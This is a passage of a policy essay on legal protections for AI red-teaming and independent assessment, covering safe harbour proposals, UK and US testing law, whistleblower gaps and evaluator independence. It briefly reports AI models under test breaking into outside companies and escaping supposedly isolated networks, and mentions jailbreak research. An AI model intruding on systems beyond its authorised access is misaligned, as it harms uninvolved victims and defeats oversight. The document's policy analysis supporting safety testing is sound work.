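The Register supported her view by quoting the researchers' own evidence, a sentence from Longpre and colleagues saying that legal safe harbours don't prevent suspensions. She also noticed that the proposed exemption covered testing of someone else's system only if the owner or operator had authorised it. The researchers' complaint was about companies that refuse authorisation, so the exemption as drafted would not have helped them.

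Her argument about cause is convincing for suspensions, which an exemption would not have prevented. It is weaker for the fear of being sued, because a researcher might accept the risk of losing an account but not of facing a lawsuit as well. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register has to consult, gave that fear more weight than she did. According to the Federal Register (2024), NTIA agreed that section 1201 wouldn't apply to most of the research but thought that certain prompts might violate it. It accepted academics' accounts of a "chilling effect" and supported an exemption that would not require the operator's permission.

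The refusal still helped researchers, because anyone threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over a new account or a jailbreak prompt can now cite the Copyright Office's analysis in their defence. But a court could disagree with that analysis, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that breaking encryption for non-security AI research probably remains illegal. The ruling also does not change the CFAA or the terms of service.

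The Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited" to fundamental questions about new technologies and urged Congress to consider those questions. The Register invited researchers to apply again if they could show that section 1201 itself was harming their work. The next ruling is due around October 2027. In the last round, petitions for new exemptions were due 14 months before the ruling, so on the same timetable a new AI petition would have been due in August 2026.

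### The proposal by Longpre and colleagues

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise both kinds of safe harbour voluntarily. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI.

#### What each side promises

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, make no DMCA claim for bypassing its protections, and waive any terms that forbid the testing. If someone else took legal action against the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

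The word "authorised" matters because a CFAA claim depends on access beyond what the owner allowed. A company that has publicly authorised the testing would find it hard to argue later that the same testing was unauthorised.

The promise can't bind prosecutors, and testing that produces illegal content needs separate rules. It also doesn't commit the company to paying a researcher's legal costs. The paper's original abstract used the phrase "indemnifying" research, which can mean covering such costs, but *Position* (2024), the version published at a conference that July, omits the word.

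Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with independent and timely reviews of applications. It would offer a transparent appeal against suspensions and restore accounts that it had wrongly penalised.

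In return, researchers would test only in-scope systems and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. They would avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or harming other users. If a flaw exposed someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies of the data.

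Both protections would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy forbids. A tester could therefore study hate speech or dangerous advice as well as ordinary security flaws.

#### Who judges good faith

In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. They want good faith to be judged by the researcher's conduct, which the researcher could defend in court if necessary. A hobbyist who followed the rules would then have the same legal protection as a professor.

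A court case takes far too long to settle a suspension, so the technical safe harbour needs faster judges. One option is to let universities and nonprofits approve researchers beforehand. Each institution would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan played a similar role in giving researchers independent access to Meta's social media data. The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. The paper sketches a procedure that combines the two:

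1. Before testing, the researcher files a form giving their name, institution, access key, research topic and timetable, and the forbidden subjects they plan to test.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, the company looks for the form. If there isn't one, it may suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, the company checks that it recognises the institution, that the flagged prompts fit the stated plan, and that nothing suggests the researcher broke the disclosure rules.
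4. If the researcher passes but the company still has concerns, it may suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This procedure is practical, but it protects researchers less than the name "safe harbour" suggests. Under step 4, a company can suspend someone who has followed every rule. A 30-day appeal could ruin a study if the developer replaces the model in the meantime. Keeping the account open during the appeal, perhaps with a lower rate limit, would be better unless there are signs of real harm.

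The third step also depends on who the researcher is, which the legal safe harbour avoids. An independent artist like Southen could fail the check on institutions, even though his suspension is the best documented in the paper. Independent researchers would need a nonprofit willing to vouch for them.

### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. None offered a full safe harbour for research on a model's behaviour. The results below are now out of date, but they show how far company policies fell short of the proposal when it was published.

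| Developer | Safe harbour | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a user or prompt | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, at its own discretion | Little | No | No |
| Cohere | Adversarial tests allowed, without a legal promise | Little | No | No |
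| Google | None | Little | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | Little | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Little | No | Yes |

OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the proposal, which suggests that public pressure can change a company's terms quickly. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat ambiguous. Cohere allowed adversarial tests if researchers immediately reported any output that broke its rules.

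Midjourney's terms, by contrast, warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that it would "come find You and collect that money from You". The clause was aimed at infringement, but it could also affect researchers, who can hardly test whether an image generator copies protected work without getting it to copy some.

### Objections and replies

A safe harbour could give criminals an excuse. Someone caught making malware could claim to be testing whether the model would help. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary by some of the proposal's authors, replies that the protection applies only to people who obey the law and follow the disclosure rules. A criminal who uses the malware and reports nothing would fail both conditions.

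This reply works well for the legal safe harbour, because a court can look at what the person has already done. It works less well for suspensions, which are meant to stop misuse before it causes harm. Registration in advance helps, since a criminal would have to give a name, find an institution and describe the plan. A technical safe harbour also doesn't require the developer to switch off any safeguards, so a registered researcher still has to get past them. Stricter vetting is reasonable for the most dangerous subjects.

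Judging good faith also costs money. Someone has to read the forms, compare them with flagged prompts and hear appeals, and developers already have backlogs of applications to their access programmes, according to the paper. The proposed solution, sharing the work with universities and nonprofits, saves the developer money but moves the cost and the risk to institutions that may have little money to cover them. A university that is held responsible for any misuse will probably approve its own well-known staff and refuse an unusual request from a student. Developers could help pay through a common fund, as long as they had no say over individual cases.

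Developers can also argue that researcher-access programmes make a safe harbour unnecessary. These programmes do offer things that a safe harbour doesn't, including free credits and sometimes deeper access. However, Longpre and colleagues report that rejected applicants often get no reply, and that researchers believe it helps to know someone at the company.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network, commissions the work and decides which of them do it. Some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. This may be a good way for OpenAI to get expert help, but it doesn't support a researcher who wants to investigate a question OpenAI hasn't asked.

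Few researchers have been sued. Longpre and colleagues don't name any AI developer that had sued a good-faith safety researcher, so the fear of lawsuits rests mainly on what happened in computer security and social media. They reply that fear can stop research even without a lawsuit. That is plausible but hard to measure, because abandoned projects leave little evidence.

The evidence on suspensions is better. The paper describes real cases, and Deng and colleagues wrote that the risk had limited their experiment. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accordingly emphasize bans in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. On this evidence, the technical safe harbour would probably help more researchers than the legal one. The legal promise is easier for companies to make, though, since a company that never intends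 to sue researchers gives up very little by saying so.

### The position in 2026

The clearest new promise is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that HackerOne launched on 20 January 2026 and that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if third parties make claims against them over authorised research.

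HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, covers misbehaviour as well as security flaws. It lists unintended outputs and ways round a model's safety measures among the things people may test. Under the guide, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw its protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. The guide doesn't name an arbitrator, so a researcher could still end up arguing with a much larger company over what those standards are.

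The framework has other limits:

- **Companies have to opt in.** HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but customers must choose the AI version themselves.
- **It doesn't widen a programme's scope.** If a company lists only its website and apps as targets, adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't add its models to the list.
- **It applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.** A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model may be unable to authorise tests of the model itself.
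- **It is mainly a legal safe harbour.** The exemptions from the terms of service might help a suspended researcher, but neither the launch statement nor the guide promises to keep accounts open or sets a deadline for appeals.

HackerOne's launch statement named no organisation that had adopted the AI safe harbour framework. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but a customer may use HackerOne's other services without adopting the framework. HackerOne also sells AI red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to invite more tests.

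The large developers have mostly kept their own rules. In January 2026, CyberScoop described Anthropic's disclosure policy as protecting research whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists, and Anthropic also wants to coordinate the timing of publication. The limit on testing is sensible for security holes, which a tester can often demonstrate once. It works badly for research on a model's behaviour, because researchers can learn little from a single bad answer about how often the model gives one.

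OpenAI's position is broader but less clear. Its disclosure page invites hackers acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", and describes the bug bounty in similar terms. OpenAI's 2024 addition on model-safety research went further but was limited to academic work. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also has a separate researcher-access programme for studying safety and misuse, which helps only the applicants OpenAI accepts.

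The 2024 survey found no safe harbour at Google and a narrow one at Meta, and it did not include xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The survey is nearly three years old, so researchers should check the current terms of all three companies before testing their models.

A frontier developer could close most of these gaps without waiting for Congress. It could adopt HackerOne's statement or an equivalent, name its models as targets, and add the account protections that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It should also publish how many researchers it suspends and how many win their appeals, because the best evidence on suspensions comes from a few people's experience before March 2024. In the meantime, HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline tests before running them. They would be wise to get the answer in writing and keep a dated record of their plan, because they may later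 have to prove good faith to someone who has seen only the flagged prompts.

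## Where safe harbour is hardest to draw

A developer can promise not to sue a researcher or close their account, but it can't excuse a crime, authorise the disclosure of a state secret or waive someone else's claim for damage to their computers. Its promise to outsiders also doesn't protect its own employees, who may lose their jobs for talking to an assessor.

| Hard case | Why the developer's promise isn't enough | What could protect people |
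|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Making the material is a crime, whatever the developer permits | Legislation |
| Weapons knowledge | Some of the information belongs to governments or is under their control | A government partner |
| Harm to outsiders | The victim keeps its own legal claims | A contract can settle who pays; only legislation could limit the claims |
| Employees who talk to assessors | The developer is also the employer | A contract for agreed assessments, legislation for everything else |

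### Abuse images that are illegal even in a test

The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK, including when the images are AI-generated. If a tester asks a model for such an image and the safeguards fail, the tester has created one. Software could delete the image before staff saw it, but the tester would still have committed the offence.

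Most companies have therefore relied on indirect methods, which AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* calls imperfect. A tester might check whether a model can produce sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, then infer that it could combine them. This inference could overstate or understate what the model can do, and it doesn't show whether a particular safeguard works.

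According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. This was a rise of 26,385%, which implies only 13 the year before.

#### Britain's authorised testers

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. The defence covers investigating whether someone has built or adapted a tool to create illegal material, and testing whether any other technology could be used to create such material. This would let investigators examine a criminal's modified model and developers test their own mainstream products.

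The government first planned a power to investigate only tools that generate child abuse images, but widened the plan in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images alongside child abuse material. The Act's list of offences also includes possessing a manual on abusing children, so the defence could cover tests of text chatbots.

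A defence that lists many offences is useful because testers can't predict what a model will produce. A criminal lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that AI images increasingly fall between photorealistic and obviously artificial, which can make it unclear which offence applies. A tester with a defence to only one offence could still be prosecuted for the other.

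The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers have to make the regulations, both Houses of Parliament have to approve them, and the government then has to authorise each tester. Until that happens, a tester who generates an abuse image has no defence under section 111. A separate new offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to create abuse images had not come into force by late August 2026.

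According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also create an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations, so the government can add a tester quickly.

AISI expected the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities. AISI planned to work with the Home Office and outside experts on rules to prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing.

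A narrow defence seems justified. Without one, developers can't tell when a safeguard has failed or whether a repair has worked. A successful test does produce the material the law is meant to suppress, possibly with the likeness of a real child. But restricting the work to a few supervised organisations limits that harm, and a developer that never tests may release a model that produces far more of this material.

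Testing remains optional, though the children's charity NSPCC argued that it should be compulsory, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. AISI acknowledges that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially of models that offenders can download and run on their own computers.

#### The United States

US federal law punishes people who knowingly produce, distribute or possess child sexual abuse images. Its definition includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects some wholly virtual images, but a separate statute punishes obscene ones. A tester can't know beforehand which of these kinds of image a model will produce.

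A limited defence covers someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It suits someone who finds an image by accident, but it is of little use to a team that deliberately provokes failures and may need hundreds of attempts.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, argued in 2025 that Congress should protect AI companies that test their models for this material in good faith. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute such testing, as it did for security research in 2022, but that promise wouldn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce state law.

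An exemption for anyone who claims good faith would give offenders an obvious excuse. The British approach avoids this by requiring authorisation before the test, so someone caught with illegal images couldn't invent a research project afterwards. Congress would do better to copy this requirement than to extend the ordinary safe harbour for researchers.

Other testers need a clause that forbids them from seeking such material and explains what to do if it appears anyway. They should stop the run, avoid copying or forwarding the output, and call a named person who has already taken legal advice on reporting it. An independent researcher who suspects a weakness could describe it to an authorised tester without trying to prove it.

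### Weapons knowledge

US law on nuclear secrets is unusually broad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons wherever it originates, unless the government has declassified it. A researcher, or a tester prompting an AI model, could in principle create a secret without seeing a classified document. In 1979, the government used the Act to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court ruled on how far the restriction extends.

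US export rules can also apply within the United States. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague may count as an export, so an assessor with international staff might need a licence to let the whole team read a transcript containing such data.

Much of the dangerous knowledge about biology and chemistry, by contrast, is in published research. The law generally restricts dangerous substances more tightly than facts about them, and intent often matters. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000, for example, makes it a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. Private organisations such as SecureBio can therefore test a model's biological knowledge under contract.

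#### Why governments do the testing

Only a government can give testers security clearance and authorise them to see classified material. A developer can't do this in its terms of service, and a court would be unlikely to accept a researcher's good intentions in place of clearance.

Grading the answers is also difficult, because an assessor without access to the secrets may not know whether a model has described a working weapon or a plausible mistake. A government expert could mark the answers, but telling the assessor which of ten designs would work could reveal a secret. The expert therefore has to grade the answers in a secure setting and give the developer a less detailed result.

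Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, found a partial solution. NNSA specialists tested Claude and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in conversations. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. This let the company improve its safeguards without receiving the weapons knowledge behind the list.

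#### The cost of depending on a government

A government partner can lose its access for political reasons. After the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, the UK spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies to keep its early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described those talks in October, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A developer that relied on AISI alone for a classified test could have had no tester just before a launch.

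A government that tests a model may also want to use it in defence or intelligence, which gives it a reason to play down problems. Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to detect. Still, letting private assessors probe nuclear weapon designs without authorisation would expose them to prosecution and spread the knowledge further.

A better arrangement would give a few specialists from outside government security clearance to review the government's tests. The developer should also publish which agency tested the model and whether the result led to any changes. If no agency is available, public questions on related science can partly substitute, but a reassuring score on those doesn't show that the model lacks the secret knowledge.

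### Harm to outsiders

In 2026, models under test broke into real companies that had not agreed to take part. The developer could promise not to sue the assessor, but it couldn't make that promise for anyone else. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). OpenAI said a notification didn't necessarily mean that someone had accessed confidential information.

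In the US, the victim of an intrusion can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the Act generally concerns intentional access, so a tester whose model escaped from a supposedly isolated network could argue that they never intended the access. A negligence claim fits such an accident better, because it depends on whether the tester took reasonable care. It isn't yet clear how courts will treat the choices an AI agent makes on its own.

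Data protection law also applies if the model reaches personal information, and a contract between a developer and an assessor can't waive the rights of the people whose data the model copied. In August 2026, the UK's data regulator said it was aware of the hacking incidents and was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

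#### Should testers have a statutory defence?

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no specific defence for security research. In 2025, the security minister said the government was considering one that would protect researchers from prosecution if they met certain safeguards. The CyberUp Campaign welcomed this as a breakthrough after years of lobbying for the change (*Security Minister*, 2025).

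The argument for a safe-harbour defence is strong when a researcher finds a security flaw in a real system, does no damage and reports it. The system's owner benefits, and without the defence the researcher might stay quiet for fear of prosecution. The argument is much weaker when an AI agent being tested breaks into a company that has nothing to do with the test. The company gains little and may have to shut down its systems to find out what happened.

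A defence against prosecution would also leave civil claims untouched. Legislators could bar those too, but they should not, because victims would then bear the losses from somebody else's experiment and testers would have less reason to check that their tests are isolated.

#### What a contract can settle

A contract can decide who ultimately pays for damage. Suppose a model under test shuts down a medical supplier's ordering system and causes £3 million of losses. The developer has agreed to cover up to £2 million of the assessor's liability, and the assessor has £500,000 of insurance. If a court holds the assessor liable for everything, the assessor must pay the remaining £500,000 itself, which could bankrupt a small nonprofit.

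There is good reason for the developer to cover the full amount unless the assessor was reckless, since the developer usually has more money and benefits from the test. Assessors may then become careless, so the contract should make the cover depend on completing the isolation checks. It should also require insurance in case the developer fails to pay.

None of this prevents a prosecution or a lawsuit by the victim. But it can speed up compensation, especially if the two organisations agree beforehand to pay undisputed losses first and argue about fault later. Narayan said in October that the British government would examine how to contain incidents involving AI agents and support the people affected. That support would matter most to victims too small to investigate an attack or hire a lawyer.

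### Employees who talk to assessors

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on that investigation.

#### Two accounts of the dismissals

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material (The Insider, *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*).

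Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

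OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

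Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them could have seen the evidence. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR, but OpenAI still named METR among its assessors in November.

The two accounts may also overlap, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an assessor. Even then, dismissing them without a written explanation would lead their colleagues to avoid assessors, because nobody would know which conversation had broken the rule. Wang warned of this effect.

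In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. He said the company told him it had dismissed him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo about its security that he had sent to the board.

#### What whistleblower law covers

Whether a whistleblower law protects a report usually depends on what the report is about and who receives it. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The report may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, or certain colleagues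 who can investigate or correct the problem.

That list doesn't include nonprofit assessors. If an employee gives METR confidential information about a dangerous model, this law doesn't clearly protect the disclosure, even if METR is already working inside the company. The law may apply if the employee instead tells a manager and the company retaliates.

Korbak's internal warnings might therefore be better protected than his conversations with METR. He would have to show that the warnings met the law's definition of danger and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

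Federal trade secrets law has a similar gap. It protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety researchers, and many worrying discoveries about a model don't involve any breach of the law.

#### What a contract could add

When a developer has agreed to an assessment, it can solve much of this without waiting for legislators. It could name the assessor as an authorised recipient, list the few kinds of information that staff must not share, and promise not to punish staff for good-faith conversations within those limits. Employees should be able to enforce that promise themselves, since an agreement between the developer and the assessor may give them no rights.

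Concern about secrets reaching competitors justifies protecting specific information, but not a rule so vague that staff whose job is to talk to assessors can't tell what is allowed. OpenAI's November agreements let assessors talk only to approved staff, which gives those staff some certainty but leaves everyone else exposed.

If the developer believes an employee broke the rules, it should explain in writing which disclosure was at fault and let an independent reviewer examine the evidence before any dismissal. The reviewer could see confidential material that neither side can publish. In a case like Korbak's, the employee would then have a specific accusation to answer, and the developer could support its account without revealing its secrets.

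A contract can't protect an employee whose company refuses outside assessment or writes weak terms. Legislators could extend legal protection to employees who disclose information to qualified assessors, at least when it is evidence of serious danger. Assessors aren't public officials, and some also work for rival developers, so the law would need to define who qualifies and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. An employee could then warn the people already examining the model without first having to prove that the danger was also a crime.

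## Independence and the right to publish

An employee's warning to an assessor about a dangerous model achieves little if the assessor can't investigate it or publish the findings. Whether the assessor can do so depends on who controls its selection and pay, the scope and methods of the work, access, and what happens to the results. The ASPIRE framework treats independence in much the same way. One way to test an assessor's independence is to ask what the developer could do if the assessor found something embarrassing.

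### Three assessors and one bad result

Suppose three assessors each find that a new model's safeguards against hacking don't work. The developer pays the first. Donors fund the second, which needs the developer's permission to use the model. A government appointed the third.

| Who controls | Paid by the developer | Funded by donors | Appointed by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | The developer | Donors pay, but the developer decides whom to let in | The government |
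| Scope and methods | The developer, through the contract | The assessor, as far as its access allows | The government |
| Access | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a law compels it |
| Results | The developer, unless the contract gives the assessor a right to publish | The assessor, apart from confidential material | The government, which may keep them secret |

A good contract could strengthen the position of the paid firm, which looks the least independent type of assessor. If the developer pays a fixed fee in advance and the firm may publish without permission, the developer can punish an unfavourable report only by hiring someone else next time. A donor-funded assessor that has signed away its right to publish is less free to report what it finds.

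An assessor funded by donors can survive a quarrel with the developer financially, but it may not get access to the next model. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The government's assessor doesn't need to please the developer to get paid, but it may have to please ministers, and without legal powers it still depends on the developer's cooperation.

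The developer controls access in all three cases, so changing who pays solves only part of the problem. A developer that controls access can also limit what gets tested. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model, but SecureBio received four and had to test less than it had planned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

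### Where the money comes from

METR relies on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced roughly $38 million for a joint project with RAND, of which METR's share was about $17 million. In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of roughly $71 million. METR also refused payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack.

METR accepts access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Free tokens are a kind of financial support. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for much of its own use of released models, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to provide it.

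Donors have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between employers. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a mild report, while a donor who believes AI is extremely dangerous might prefer an alarming one. Assessors should therefore name their large donors and ask them to declare any stakes in AI companies.

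Commercial assessors, such as the benchmarking company Vals AI, have to earn their income from customers. The data company Scale has an agreement with the US government's AI safety institute, now CAISI, under which a developer can have Scale test its model and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This makes testing easier for small developers and saves the government money, but it also lets developers share only good results. A public register of tests, with each entry made before testing starts, would at least show how many results were missing.

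Sometimes an assessor earns most of its income from a developer through work other than the assessment. Accenture, whose staff work as embedded evaluators at Anthropic, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR noted that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

#### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

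An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set qualifications for assessors. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a protected way to report interference, and to rotate so that none works with the same developer for too long. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, which would make rotation difficult at present.

The proposal is an improvement because it removes the developer's control over the assessor's selection and pay. But it is voluntary, and its suggested founder is the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. A developer unhappy with the fund's choices could stop contributing or give the assessor poor access. A compulsory levy would stop it from withholding money, but assessors would also need a legal right of access.

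### Lessons from financial auditing

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to listed companies they audit and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor.

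Koivula and Tlaie also write that financial incentives systematically bias auditors' findings in favour of management, but the research is more mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of manipulating reported earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that a company might fail. Both studies are correlational, and companies that buy more non-audit services may differ in other ways.

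*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, gives stronger evidence from a field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors later received bonuses for accuracy.

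Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. An AI assessment fund should probably also pay a second team to repeat a sample of each assessor's tests.

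The comparison with AI has limits. A technician can measure a chimney again, but two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Financial auditors also work to detailed standards. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, whereas an AI developer can often release its model without any outside assessment. This gives the developer more power over assessors than Enron had over Andersen. The financial incentives may be smaller in AI, but the threat of losing the work altogether is greater.

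### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Adopters fill in a checklist about their access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies each of the standard's five main parts.

| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | It asks for a version close to the one the public will get and another without safeguards. If its access was inadequate, it says so in the report. |
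| Conflicts of interest | It accepts no payment that depends on the results and no control by a developer. It discloses funding and other conflicts. |
| Analytic autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing. The developer sees the report beforehand and may identify confidential business information. |
| Transparent methods and results | It publishes the tests, settings, results and dates of access. |
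| Sensitive information | It may withhold dangerous details or protected intellectual property. The developer can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. |

**Access and resources.** According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An assessor can receive far less time and still complete the checklist, as SecureBio did with Astra, so this part of the standard does more to require disclosure of poor conditions than to prevent them. The disclosure was still useful in the Astra case because it let readers give the result less weight.

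**Conflicts of interest.** Section 2.2 requires that the developer of the tested system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, including any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator. One question is whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 doesn't rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

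The employment question also covers only current employment. Someone who recently left the developer, or hopes to join it soon, can truthfully answer "no". One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The question didn't require METR to disclose this, but METR seems to have done so anyway, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as the source.

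The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could use the same period and add job negotiations. Banning everyone with such a connection would be harder, since people with the right skills have usually worked with AI companies. Two American heart associations have a sensible compromise for their medical guidelines, letting a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator in talks about a job could run tests while colleagues wrote the conclusions.

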